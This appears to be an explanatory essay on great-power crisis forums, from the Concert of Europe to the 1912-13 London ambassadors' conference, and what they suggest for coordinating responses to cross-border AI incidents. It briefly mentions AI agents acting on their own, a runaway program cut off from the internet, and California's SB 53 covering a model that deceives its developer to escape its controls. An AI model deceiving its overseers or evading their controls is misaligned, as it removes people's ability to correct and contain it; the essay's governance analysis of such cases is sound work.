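# Great-power crisis forums and cross-border AI incidents

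## What a crisis forum is and what an AI incident is

A great-power crisis forum is a meeting or standing body in which the strongest states of their time consult about a crisis that concerns them all and try to agree on a response. No authority stands above the members, so the forum can act only when they agree. The wider arrangement is called a concert of powers, after the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers of the nineteenth century met in small conferences to keep local quarrels from growing into a general war. Conference diplomacy means handling a crisis in one joint meeting instead of through separate exchanges between pairs of governments.

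AI has given governments a new reason to be interested in crisis forums. An AI system can now do damage in several countries within hours, and the states best placed to stop it may be rivals. Small groups of rival powers have at times contained regional crises. Whether such a group can coordinate the response to an AI incident that crosses borders depends a good deal on what the forum is expected to do, since governments that can pass each other a warning may be unable to agree on anything further. It also depends on which events count as AI incidents, and existing laws and definitions differ on this.

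### Great powers, regional crises and containment

A great power is a sovereign state that other states recognise as able to exert influence across the world. It usually has great military and economic strength, and smaller states consider its likely opinion before they act. Scholars dispute the exact criteria, but formal recognition settles part of the question. The clearest modern example is a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. Membership of a great-power forum therefore depends on a state's power rather than its proximity to the crisis, and the people whose territory is in dispute may have no seat.

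A crisis is a situation in which governments see a serious danger and have little time to decide how to respond. A regional crisis begins among states or peoples in one part of the world where outside powers have allies, territory or prestige at stake. A local war can then draw those powers in one after another.

Containment means stopping a crisis from spreading to more states or, in a software incident, to more systems. (The American Cold War policy of the same name, which aimed to limit Soviet influence, is a different thing.) Containment does not remove the causes of the crisis. A forum can contain a war by keeping all outside powers out of it while the local armies fight on, and the same quarrel may break out again a year later. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) divides recovery from an AI incident into four layers: containing the incident, restoring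 control, repairing the technical systems, and returning society to its former state. An operator who has cut a runaway program off from the internet has dealt with only the first layer. This does not recover stolen data, and a hospital whose records the program has scrambled still cannot treat its patients normally.

### Four things a forum may do

Forums differ in which of four jobs their members want them to do, and a forum that does one job well may never attempt another.

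- Warn. One member tells the others that something has happened or is about to happen. The usual term is notification, and it commits neither side to joint action. It needs a contact who answers and a sender willing to admit to trouble.
- Establish facts. The members work out together what happened, how far it has spread and who or what caused it. The last of these is attribution, often the hardest part, because the evidence may sit inside one member's secret services or private companies.
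- Decide jointly. The members settle on a common course, which may be as modest as an agreement that nobody will intervene.
- Act jointly. The members carry out the course together, each doing its part at the agreed time.

Each job requires more of governments than the one before it. Giving a warning brings some embarrassment, while shared fact-finding can expose secrets. A joint decision limits what a government may do on its own, and joint action carries the risk that its partners will not do their share. The jobs do not have to follow in strict sequence, however. Delegates can agree on a course while privately disputing the facts, and they can adopt a common decision but leave each government to apply it alone. A hotline between two capitals serves only to warn, which may be all its founders intended.

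International work on AI emergencies has so far concentrated on the less demanding items on the list. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries on their AI governance, has a heading for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises that counts membership of emergency cooperation networks, information-sharing arrangements that cover AI, joint safety notices, and multinational exercises with AI scenarios. These all concern information or rehearsal, so a country could score full marks on them without ever having made a decision with another government during a live emergency.

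Fact-finding has its own requirements. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of two incidents of 2026 in which AI systems acted on their own, finds that coordination failed among the responsible organisations as well as among the machines. It finds that there was no common definition of a reportable incident, no preserved record of the evidence, and no settled terms on which independent investigators could see that record. Companies hold much of this evidence, but not all of it. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point to state-run influence campaigns that left no trace in any AI developer's systems. Only intelligence services and investigative journalists uncovered these campaigns, so a forum that relied on company reports alone would have missed them.

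### How "standing" a forum is

A forum is more or less "standing" depending on how much its members have settled before a crisis begins. With an ad hoc conference they have settled nothing, so during the crisis somebody must propose the meeting, find a host, get the others to agree on who may attend, and draft an agenda. A power that expects an outcome it dislikes can refuse at any of these steps, and an argument over the guest list can last until a meeting would no longer help.

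A contact group is a small informal group of states that forms around one particular crisis. It has to organise itself only once, after which the same officials keep meeting, usually until the crisis ends. A forum with a fixed roster is more permanent. Its members know in advance who belongs and perhaps who may call a meeting, but it has no staff between sessions. A standing forum in the full sense has fixed its members, meeting place and procedure before any crisis. The most permanent kind is an organ with its own staff, including a duty officer who answers the telephone at night and people who remember how the last case was handled. The UN Security Council comes close to this, since each member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times.

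States can also prepare a procedure without creating an institution. *The Crowd in the Machine* describes how Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders developed a joint operating procedure for an earthquake and practised the cross-border response in a simulation.

The main argument for preparation is speed. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, observes that crises accelerate the use of existing mandates, forums and emergency procedures but rarely produce new ones. In a separate analysis of AI crises, Chatham House judges that pure improvisation would probably take too long, and recommends ready-made commitments that states could adopt at short notice. It concedes that using them would still depend on political will during the crisis. This is a serious limitation, since a permanent organ with a large staff can sit in deadlock while willing governments improvise a meeting and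 reach a decision in a day. A roster drawn up for one kind of crisis may also leave out a state that is essential to the next. A standing forum saves the time spent on arranging to meet. That saving is modest in a crisis that unfolds over months, but in an emergency of a few hours it may determine whether the members confer at all.

### What counts as an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, has a broad definition of an AI incident, which it uses in its own public monitor of such cases. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out for the OECD after a review of more than thirty existing frameworks. An AI incident, on this definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm.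 Four kinds of harm count:

- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition is intentionally broad. It covers accidents, deliberate misuse, and harm that arises when two AI systems interact. It also covers harm during development, so a company that infringes copyright while training a model may have caused an AI incident before anyone has used the product. Most AI incidents in this sense clearly do not belong in a great-power forum.

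Perset and Aranda therefore add grades of severity. A serious AI incident involves, for instance, a death or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. They also distinguish incidents, in which harm has happened, from AI hazards, in which harm could plausibly follow. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is a hazard and so is not an "incident" in the OECD's sense.

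*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares other definitions, which differ on whether harm must already have occurred. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses and allegations. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, falls between the two. Most of its categories require harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

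Disagreement extends beyond near misses. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes a closed-door discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025. They disagreed about whether an incident must be a technical failure or may also be the criminal use of a system that works as its makers intended. They also disagreed about diffuse effects with no single starting point, such as rapid job losses from automation.

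The wider definition of an AI incident, which includes near misses, is more useful for a crisis forum. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Containment is most valuable before harm has spread, and a forum that could discuss only confirmed harm would often meet too late. The wider definition also produces more false alarms, so the choice of thresholds for calling the powers together matters more.

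No text yet gives rival powers a shared vocabulary for AI incidents. China does not belong to the OECD and has its own category. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the national emergency plan that China released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. So China and the United States both regard AI emergencies as something to prepare for, but their officials could still disagree about whether a given event belongs on a crisis forum's agenda.

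The OECD's later work also goes little beyond vocabulary. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that reports from different countries can be compared. The paper states that the framework offers no guidance on what to do after an incident. The framework could help with warning and fact-finding, but it leaves decision and action to governments.

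### Agents, frontier developers and safety institutes

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task on its own over many steps. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent may search the web, write and run programs, log in to other computers and start further agents, often without a person approving each step. Because an agent works fast and can reach other computers, an incident can begin and end within a few hours.

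A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which the early signs of most types of AI incident are visible almost exclusively to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. A developer can also sometimes end an incident by closing an account or switching off a model. Older crisis forums dealt with armies and fleets that governments commanded directly. In an AI incident, the governments in the forum may first need a private firm to tell them what happened and to stop it.

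An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Several governments have renamed theirs security institutes or standards centres, and the network that links them is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As The Future Society explains, governments designed these institutes to give technical support and did not give them enforcement powers. Companies voluntarily let them examine models before release, and might stop doing so if the institutes could also punish them. An institute could therefore help a forum establish facts, but it could not order a developer to shut anything down.

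### What makes an incident cross borders

A cross-border AI incident is one whose cause, harm or remedy lies in more than one state. In the typical case, according to The Future Society, a company in one country develops a model that runs on computers in a second and causes harm in a third. The person who set the system to work may live in a fourth.

The remedy is the easiest of the three elements to overlook. Suppose a local firm's agent damages a port's computers, and all the victims are in the same country. If the agent runs in a foreign data centre, the government cannot stop it without help from abroad. The incident is then cross-border even though all the harm is domestic.

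Severity is separate from whether an incident crosses borders. A self-driving lorry that kills ten people in one city is a serious incident that the national authorities can handle alone. An agent that sends junk messages from servers in twenty countries crosses many borders but hardly matters. Taken literally, the definition also covers an enormous number of trivial cases, because people worldwide use models from a handful of American and Chinese companies. Gomez and colleagues use a narrower test, under which an incident has spread across borders in a way that matters if containing it requires international coordination. The actor's intent is not part of the test, since investigators can rarely determine it in the first hours and the need for help is the same either way.

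The four jobs of a forum look different in such a case than in a war scare. For example, an agent of unknown origin might be breaking into power companies in several countries. To warn the others, a government would have to tell them what its companies were seeing, and might also have to admit that the agent came from its own territory. To establish facts, the governments would need activity logs from a developer and from the firms that rent out the computers, and some of those logs would hold trade secrets or evidence of espionage. A joint decision might be to cut the agent off everywhere at once, so that it could not move between data centres. Joint action would then require companies in rival states to cut it off within minutes of each other, on the word of governments that do not trust one another.

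## How the Concert of Europe handled crises

The Concert of Europe grew out of the coalition that defeated Napoleon. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia founded it in 1814 and 1815 and admitted France in 1818. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, counts 26 meetings of the Concert between 1814 and 1913. The early ones were congresses, which monarchs or foreign ministers attended in person. After 1822 almost all were conferences, where the powers' ambassadors in the host country negotiated. The Concert had a recognized membership, which grew over time, but it never had a headquarters or a staff.

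### The rules of a great-power conference

The powers wrote down almost none of their procedure. Some rules come from the treaties of 1814 to 1818, and historians have inferred the rest from what governments did.

Only the great powers made the decisions. In a secret clause of the First Treaty of Paris, in May 1814, the four allies agreed to decide the settlement of Europe themselves. Smaller states still sent delegations to the Congress of Vienna that autumn, expecting to argue their claims. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, describes how the great powers bargained informally among themselves and had a wider committee of eight states approve the results. They told the king of Saxony that he would lose half his kingdom and that they had come "not to have his opinion, but his consent". Small states got a better hearing at some later conferences, such as the London talks on Belgian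 independence. Belgium and the Netherlands both took part in those talks, but the five powers set the terms and used threats when either of them refused.

The great powers also reached decisions among themselves without voting, by looking for terms they could all accept and pressing whoever held out. Prussia wanted all of Saxony in 1815, and the others made it settle for part. Lascurettes believes a formal Prussian veto would have wrecked the congress.

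By custom, any of the powers could propose a conference, but none had to attend. In 1839 Prince Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, proposed a meeting in Vienna on the war between the Ottoman sultan and his Egyptian vassal. The plan failed because of a diplomatic problem with Russia, and the powers met in London the next year instead.

In Lascurettes's view, the most important rule was that no state could change Europe's borders without the consent of the great powers, or at least without consulting them. To reassure one another, the powers often promised in writing to take nothing for themselves. Britain, France and Russia did so in 1827, when they agreed to impose an armistice on the Ottoman Empire and its Greek rebels. They promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or special commercial advantage.

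The powers were also supposed to avoid humiliating one another. For example, according to the historian Richard Elrod, whom Lascurettes quotes, they never invited a lesser state to a conference if it was the enemy of a great power.

The great powers failed to agree on a rule about revolutions. After the 1820 risings in Spain and Naples, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to use force against any state whose revolution threatened others. Britain rejected this as a general principle, although it accepted that Austria could intervene in Naples, which lay within the Austrian sphere of influence. The powers never resolved the disagreement, but they continued to meet on other matters.

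### Belgium and Luxembourg

In 1815 the powers joined Belgium to the Netherlands under the Dutch king to strengthen the barrier against France. The Belgians revolted in August 1830 and declared independence in October. France sympathised with the Belgians and Prussia with the Dutch, while Tsar Nicholas I of Russia mobilised troops to put the revolt down. Britain feared that an independent Belgium would move closer to France, but it did not want Prussia to expand either. The revolt could easily have drawn all four powers into a war.

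The conference opened in London on 4 November, according to EHNE, a French online encyclopaedia of European history. The five powers decided to separate Belgium from the Netherlands and promised to seek no gains from the separation. In January 1831 they sent a joint ultimatum to the Dutch king, and then another to the Belgians. Louis-Philippe, the new king of France, turned down a Belgian proposal to put his son on the Belgian throne, and Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince, became king of the Belgians in July. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, said that the negotiators had "behaved as though they constituted a European cabinet".

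The Dutch attacked Belgium in August 1831. A French army drove them out without waiting for the other powers, which approved the intervention on condition that the French then leave. France tried to keep a small piece of territory, but Britain objected, and France settled for the demolition of several border forts. When the Dutch refused to give up Antwerp, France sent an army again in late 1832, this time under an agreement with Britain, whose navy blockaded the Dutch ports. The French marched home three days after the Dutch surrendered the city. The Dutch king held out for some years, and the powers had to reopen the conference in 1838. The final settlement of 1839 made Belgium independent and permanently neutral, with the great powers as guarantors. Only France and Britain had used force to carry out the decision that all five powers had taken.

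The Luxembourg crisis of 1867 was a direct quarrel between two great powers, France and Prussia. The grand duchy belonged to the Dutch king but had been a member of the German Confederation, the league of German states that broke up in 1866 when Prussia fought Austria. Prussian soldiers still garrisoned the duchy, and France threatened war unless they left. The powers, which now included Italy, met in London in May and signed a treaty on the 11th, after less than two weeks of talks. The treaty made Luxembourg permanently neutral, so Prussia gave up its garrison and France did not get the duchy.

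The guarantee for Luxembourg was weaker than the one for Belgium. Each power had its own duty to defend Belgium, but the guarantors of Luxembourg were obliged to act only together, so one unwilling power could release the rest.

### The Crimea and Denmark

The Crimean War began with a dispute between France and Russia over which of them should protect Christians in the Ottoman Empire. In July 1853 Russian troops occupied the Danubian Principalities, Ottoman vassal states in what is now Romania. Diplomats from Austria, Prussia, Britain and France then drew up a compromise, the Vienna Note, which Russia accepted and the sultan refused. (Slantchev places the invasion after the refusal, but the troops crossed the border several weeks before the note was written.) He writes that Britain and France undermined the note they had helped to write. The powers had answered a weaker state's refusal with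 an ultimatum in 1831, but in 1853 two of them sided with the state that refused, and by the following spring they were at war with Russia.

The peace of 1856 broke the rule against humiliation. Russia, a Black Sea power, had to accept the sea's neutralisation and could no longer keep a war fleet there. Slantchev argues that these terms turned Russia from a supporter of the European settlement into a state that wanted to overturn it.

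The Danish king ruled Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies that German nationalists claimed. When Denmark tried to absorb Schleswig in 1848, the duchies revolted with Prussian help. Russia, with British and French backing, warned Prussia against invading Denmark. The Prussian king sought an armistice, and a conference in London later restored the old arrangement. Denmark tried again with a new constitution in 1863, and Prussia and Austria invaded together early in 1864. The powers met in London that spring and obtained a ceasefire. But Prussia and Austria opposed any negotiated settlement, as Lascurettes records, so the talks failed and Denmark lost both duchies.

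In both crises the powers did hold a conference, so the difficulty of arranging one cannot explain the failures.

### Shared norms

The historian Paul Schroeder thinks that European statesmen changed their outlook after learning from the Napoleonic wars to accept common norms, respect law, and aim for a balance of rights, duties and satisfactions among the powers instead of a balance of power. Elrod similarly finds that the powers agreed on the need for peace among themselves, and that this consensus survived their quarrel about revolutions.

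The Belgian crisis gives the norms explanation a good deal of support. France twice sent an army into Belgium and twice withdrew it, and Louis-Philippe refused a throne for his own son. Yet Russia also mobilised, and France asked for land until Britain objected, which looks more like caution than changed beliefs. The norms explanation explains the later failures fairly well. Lascurettes points out that the revolutions of 1848 drove the last of the Concert's architects from power. Their successors had little experience of its habits and worried more about public opinion at home. The Luxembourg crisis is harder to explain this way, because the powers settled that dangerous quarrel eleven years after the Crimean War had supposedly ended the old consensus. Lascurettes acknowledges that the powers kept a weaker habit of meeting and that later conferences often succeeded, though not on the issues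 that mattered most to them.

Slantchev objects that Schroeder infers the change of outlook from the peaceful behaviour it is meant to explain, and does not show what caused it. The Vienna negotiators also did not always behave as if their outlook had changed. Russia kept most of Poland because its army was already there, and Tsar Alexander I boasted of his 200,000 men in Warsaw and invited the others to drive him out. These are serious points, although Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, thinks Slantchev gives norms too little weight.

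### Information and the cost of bargaining

A second explanation is about the conferences themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that frequent meetings showed governments what the others intended, which reduced suspicion and made cheating harder. Meetings also save effort, because five powers that negotiate only in pairs need ten exchanges to compare their positions, and a government can say different things in each. Lascurettes adds that states which met about many subjects could break a deadlock on one by giving way on another.

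Dan Lindley, also a political scientist, agrees that the Concert made intentions clearer but, according to Slantchev, argues that this often made threats more effective. A government that knows what its rivals will fight for is less likely to start a war by miscalculation. The Belgian case fits this argument well, since France dropped its claim to land once it knew that Britain was opposed.

Information helped less in the other cases. In 1853 the diplomats produced a compromise text within weeks, but they had no common will to enforce it. In 1864 a clearer view of everyone's intentions may even have helped the invaders, because no great power was prepared to fight for Denmark. The Luxembourg conference is a better example of what a meeting can add, because France and Prussia each had reasons to avoid a war and the conference gave them a way to back down together.

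### A settlement that enforced itself

Slantchev assumes that governments in 1815 wanted much the same things as their eighteenth-century predecessors, but argues that the map had changed. He calls the result a self-enforcing equilibrium, in which each power kept to the settlement because it would have lost by breaking it, given what it expected the others to do.

1. With no authority above them, states respect a border only if they are content with what they have or expect to fail if they try for more.
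2. A threat deters only if carrying it out would serve the interests of the state that makes it, and if that state can hurt the challenger badly enough.
3. In 1815 both wealth and military strength came largely from territory. A challenger would therefore demand land, and the loss would fall on particular states with a reason to resist.
4. The strongest states have to be content, since nobody can deter them. In 1816 Russia had about 800,000 soldiers, more than the other four powers combined, and Britain dominated the seas. Both had obtained most of what they wanted at Vienna.
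5. The less contented states have to face resistance wherever they might expand. The negotiators helped to ensure this by replacing more than 350 small German states with 38. The conquest of a larger state would change the balance more abruptly, and so give other powers a stronger reason to step in.

The table gives his view of each power's position.

| Power | What it gained or kept in 1815 | Where it might have expanded | Who had reason to resist |
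|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Colonies with naval bases; friendly states on the North Sea coast | Nowhere on the continent | No coalition could match it at sea |
| Russia | Most of the Duchy of Warsaw | Ottoman lands, outside the settlement | Britain above all |
| Austria | Northern Italy; formal leadership of the German Confederation | Little that it could have defended | France in Italy; Prussia in Germany |
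| Prussia | The Rhineland and part of Saxony | The rest of Germany | Austria, Russia and France |
| France | Lenient terms and a place among the powers | Belgium, the Rhineland and Italy | All four of the others |

The powers could enforce the settlement without an organisation ordering them to fight. British delegates said in 1818 that the treaties created no positive duty to defend the settlement, and that enforcement lay with "such of the injured States as might at the moment think fit". Slantchev regards this as a strength because, when every member has to resist every attack, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Under the Concert, enforcement fell to the powers with the most to lose, and a challenger could work out in advance which powers those would be.

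He also expects dissatisfied powers to test the threat occasionally and retreat when they find it real. France did so in 1840, when it backed the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan. The other four powers signed an agreement without it. France mobilised close to half a million soldiers, but Louis-Philippe refused to go to war and forced his chief minister to resign.

Of the four cases, Belgium fits this argument best. France's warning deterred Prussia from intervening, which also stopped the Russian troops, because they could not reach Belgium without crossing Prussia. The French government knew that annexing much of Belgium would mean war with the rest of Europe. The two Danish crises come close to a controlled comparison because Denmark made the same move over the same duchy in both. Slantchev thinks the main difference was that Russia was no longer willing to restrain Prussia in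 the second crisis, but Austria also fought beside Prussia in 1864, and Prussia had new leaders.

The argument explains the Crimean War less fully. The Ottoman Empire had taken no part in the Napoleonic Wars, so the Vienna negotiators could not redraw its borders. Slantchev thinks the French emperor Napoleon III used this gap to set Russia against the other powers. But the gap had existed since 1815, and the powers had come through earlier Ottoman crises without fighting each other. The gap shows where the Concert was weak but doesn't fully explain why war came in 1853. Similarly, many of the 1815 borders had changed by 1867. France and Prussia could still deter each other, but they needed the conference to agree on terms.

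The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, whom Lascurettes quotes, raises another objection. She argues that the founders did not trust the redrawn map to keep the peace, so they renewed their alliance in November 1815 and added an article on regular consultation. Slantchev treats the conferences as a way to coordinate powers that already had reasons to cooperate. The two views can be combined. In Belgium, the balance of threats kept the powers from seizing territory, but someone still had to draw a border and choose a king whom all five could accept.

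### The case that the Concert did little

Lascurettes places Korina Kagan's *The Myth of the European Concert* among the sceptical accounts, which hold that the Concert never existed or that it was rhetoric with little effect on what states did. Kagan studied the crises between 1821 and 1841 over the Eastern Question, the long dispute about the declining Ottoman Empire. Slantchev cites her for the finding that relations among the powers in those crises were not especially cooperative. The events partly support her. Russia went to war with the Ottomans in 1828, less than a year after it had joined Britain and France in a common policy on Greece, and in 1840 the other four powers forced France to back down.

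McMillan (2007) shows in *The Conduct of Conduct* that governments often joined a rival's action because they distrusted the rival and wanted to restrain it. Britain and France took their own measures against the Ottomans during the war of 1828 so that Russia would not conduct it alone. In 1830 the British ambassador in Paris was worried by a French expedition to Algeria and suggested joining it. McMillan says that this method failed all the time.

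The strongest evidence against Kagan is that great powers rarely fought each other during the Concert era. By one count that Slantchev cites, they fought each other 20 times between 1715 and 1814, and only once, in the Crimea, during the Concert era. The earlier period was much longer, but that alone does not explain so large a difference. The count does not prove that the Concert kept the peace. Kagan's cases also come from the one region that the Vienna settlement left out, so they are weaker evidence about Belgium.

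### Whether a concert needs a great war first

Jervis claimed that concerts arise only after a great war against a would-be hegemon, a state that tries to dominate all the others. He reasoned that such a war makes governments unusually afraid of another one. It also creates close bonds among the victors, who still see the defeated state as a danger and do not want it as an ally.

Slantchev agrees that the war was necessary but gives a different reason: Napoleon had swept away so many small states that the victors could redraw central Europe. He doubts that the war bound the allies together, because in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their ally Prussia. He also doubts that fear of war lasts, since the great wars that ended in 1648 and 1763 did not stop governments from fighting again.

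Humphreys objects that Jervis takes his definition of a concert directly from the nineteenth-century case, so it seems to rule out a concert that states create to avoid a great war. Humphreys would instead define a concert by its purpose. Great powers that recognise each other's status try to reduce the risk of war among themselves by accommodating some of their competing interests, while they continue to compete over others. Under this definition, a concert need not follow a great war, as it did in 1815. This does not show that a concert has worked without such a war, and scholars disagree about whether any later arrangement counts as a concert.

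### The Concert's institutional features

Humphreys also warns that other procedures might have served the powers equally well, so the evidence for any single feature is limited. Different explanations support the main features.

- A small membership made up only of great powers. This follows most directly from Slantchev's argument, because the settlement depended on the states that could overturn or defend it. It also kept bargaining simple.
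- Conferences that any member could propose, usually among ambassadors already in one capital. The case for these rests on information and lower bargaining costs. The Crimean and Danish failures show that meeting was not enough.
- Decisions by agreement, with no formal veto. Those who stress norms see a shared wish for consensus here, while Slantchev would put Prussia's retreat over Saxony down to its weakness.
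- Written promises to seek no gains. These fit the norms explanation, and they also gave the other powers a clear standard for spotting a cheat.
- Care not to humiliate a great power. Elrod and Schroeder treat this as a norm. Slantchev's account of Russia after 1856 gives a reason of self-interest for the same rule.
- A hearing for small states without a share in the decision. Lower bargaining costs are the main argument for it, but it worked only while the powers were willing to enforce their terms together.
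- Neutral states between rivals, as in Belgium and Luxembourg. Slantchev's reasoning supports them, since neutrality denied the territory to every power and gave the others grounds to resist whoever tried to take it.
- Enforcement by the powers most directly affected, under limits that the others had approved. This is the feature for which Slantchev's explanation is strongest, and the French withdrawals from Belgium are the best example.

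## The London conference of 1912-13 and the conference that never met in 1914

The Concert of Europe held its last conference in London between December 1912 and August 1913. The ambassadors of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy and Russia met with Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, to keep a Balkan war from drawing in their own governments. No great power went to war with another during the conference. In July 1914, during a new Balkan crisis, Grey proposed a similar conference. Germany refused, and by 4 August five of the six powers were at war.

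Grey always held that this refusal had settled the matter. Historians disagree about how much the 1912-13 conference achieved and whether Grey's faith in it made him slow to act in 1914.

### Why the First Balkan War was dangerous

In 1912 the Ottoman Empire still ruled a broad strip of Europe from Constantinople to the Adriatic Sea. Russia helped Serbia and Bulgaria form an alliance against it that spring, and Greece and Montenegro joined them. The four states went to war in October and overran most of the territory within weeks.

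Serbia's victories alarmed Austria-Hungary, which had millions of South Slav subjects whom Serbian nationalists hoped to unite with Serbia. Austria had annexed Bosnia in 1908 over Serbian and Russian protests, and Russia's leaders remembered giving way as a humiliation. Now the Serbian army was marching to the Adriatic through lands with many Albanian inhabitants. Austria set three conditions: an autonomous Albania, no Serbian port on the Adriatic, and an assurance of good behaviour from Serbia.

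Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, treated a Serbian port as a question of Russian prestige, though Russia had nothing material to gain from it. In mid-November he told the British ambassador that he would rather settle the matter "once for all with the sword" than postpone a conflict he thought inevitable.

The alliances made this dangerous for everyone. Germany and Italy were Austria's partners in the Triple Alliance. France was Russia's ally, and Britain had looser agreements with both, a grouping known as the Triple Entente. Germany seemed willing to defend Austria, and France did not want to be seen holding Russia back. British officials thought Russia was being unreasonable, but Grey wrote that Britain could not take Austria's side against it. In early December he and a colleague hinted to Germany that Britain might join a general war. Meanwhile, Austria had mobilised part of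 its army, and the mobilisation had cost 200 million crowns by the end of the year, according to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, a popular history series.

### How the ambassadors came to meet

Governments had talked of a joint approach since before the war began, but on 19 November Grey still thought a French proposal for a conference premature. Two days later Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, pressed him for a great-power agreement on Albania, Serbia's access to the sea and several other questions. Grey agreed to informal talks and suggested that the powers' ambassadors in Paris hold them. He later took most of the credit for the conference, though the immediate push had come from Germany.

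The conference then depended on Russia. On 25 November Sazonov agreed that, instead of Serbia getting its own port, all Albanian ports would be neutral under an international guarantee. He hesitated on the 27th, prompting a Foreign Office official to call him "a sad wobbler", but accepted again later that day. The French ambassador in Berlin wanted the Balkan states to attend, while Grey insisted on the great powers alone. The governments also disagreed about where to meet. The National Archives' *Folio 178* (1912), a telegram from Grey to St Petersburg on 6 December, still concerns the choice of capital. The governments compromised on London, and the ambassadors met there on 17 December, 26 days after Grey had agreed to talk.

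The meeting was simple to arrange because the ambassadors already lived in London, knew Grey well and could consult their governments by telegraph, so nobody had to appoint a special delegation. Grey also promised as little as possible. He told the House of Commons on 10 December that the ambassadors would engage in "informal and non-committal consultations", and added, "It will not be a Conference" (Hansard, 1912). He probably chose this wording because a government could join a consultation without binding itself to the result, and could change its position there without a public defeat.

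The Balkan allies and the Ottomans had a separate conference at St James's Palace, which opened on 16 December. This allowed the great powers to settle their own differences before they confronted the smaller states, and meant that a breakdown in one set of talks did not end the other. In January 1913 Ottoman officers who opposed the proposed peace seized power in Constantinople. The ambassadors continued their talks even though, as the Russian diplomat Nekljudov (1920) recalled in *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917*, the war had resumed and the peace conference had suspended its sittings by the beginning of February.

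According to Mental Floss, they met 63 times, or almost twice a week for eight months. That is plausible for people who lived in the same city, but the figure comes from a popular account and needs to be checked against the diplomatic records.

### The port and Scutari

The ambassadors quickly agreed on an autonomous Albania and on commercial access for Serbia through a neutral Albanian port. According to Mental Floss, a Serbian diplomat told Grey on 20 December that Serbia would accept whatever the great powers decided.

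Russia had conceded the main point, Serbia's claim to a port, before the conference opened, for several reasons. Serbia was keeping large gains inland, so Russia could give way without abandoning its client. Austria had waited instead of attacking, and the Russian prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, had talked the tsar out of a partial mobilisation. Grey had also told the Russian ambassador that the port was "really not worth a European war".

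The strategic-studies scholar Jared McKinney therefore concludes that the conference encouraged and formalised Russia's retreat but did not cause it. This seems right about the port, although the prospect of a meeting gave Sazonov a respectable way to retreat, since he could accept an internationally guaranteed plan more easily than an Austrian demand.

The ambassadors had more to do on Albania's borders. During the quarrel over the port, Sazonov had promised to make difficulties about Albania, and he now tried to win as many of its market towns as possible for Serbia and Montenegro. Grey did little to stop him. On the second day of the conference, Grey told Lichnowsky that he was unwilling to oppose Russia's claims further because he had already done so much over the port.

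The worst dispute was over Scutari, a largely Albanian city now called Shkodër. Ottoman troops still held it against a Montenegrin siege. Austria wanted the city for Albania and Russia wanted it for Montenegro. In January Grey described it as a bomb that might set the whole of Europe on fire. After months of bargaining, Russia agreed in March that Scutari should be Albanian, and Austria gave up Djakova, a town further east, to Serbia.

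King Nicholas of Montenegro ignored the decision. In April warships from Austria, Britain, France, Germany and Italy blockaded his coast to pressure him to give way. Russia sent no ships, but Sazonov had urged Britain and France to take part so that Austria would not act alone. The fleet could not reach Scutari, which lies inland, and the city surrendered to the Montenegrins later that month. Austria then threatened to drive them out by itself and mobilised troops along the border. King Nicholas yielded on 4 May.

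Sazonov had warned for months that separate Austrian action would have the gravest consequences. In April he changed his mind and said that Russia had no sufficient reason to fight, because Austria would only be enforcing a collective decision, and only against Montenegro. Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, complained that Sazonov could have spared everyone "considerable anxiety" by saying so earlier.

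Scutari is better evidence than the port that the conference helped. Because Russia had approved the joint decision, it could accept an Austrian threat to enforce it. But the combined fleet had failed to move Montenegro, which gave way only after a threat from Austria alone, and nobody could be sure that Sazonov would not change his mind again if King Nicholas held out.

Opinions of Grey's chairmanship also vary. *The Conference of Ambassadors in London, 1912-13*, a University of Chicago thesis, attributes his success to his impartiality and to political support in Britain. McKinney thinks he was indifferent to the merits of each dispute and cared most about keeping Russia's friendship. These judgements are compatible, since Grey had no stake in any Albanian town, which made him a convenient chairman, but he let Russia have its way on most of them. Austria noticed this, and at the end of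 January the British ambassador in Vienna predicted that in the next Serbian crisis Austria would refuse to let Russia interfere and would settle the dispute by itself.

### What the conference did not stop

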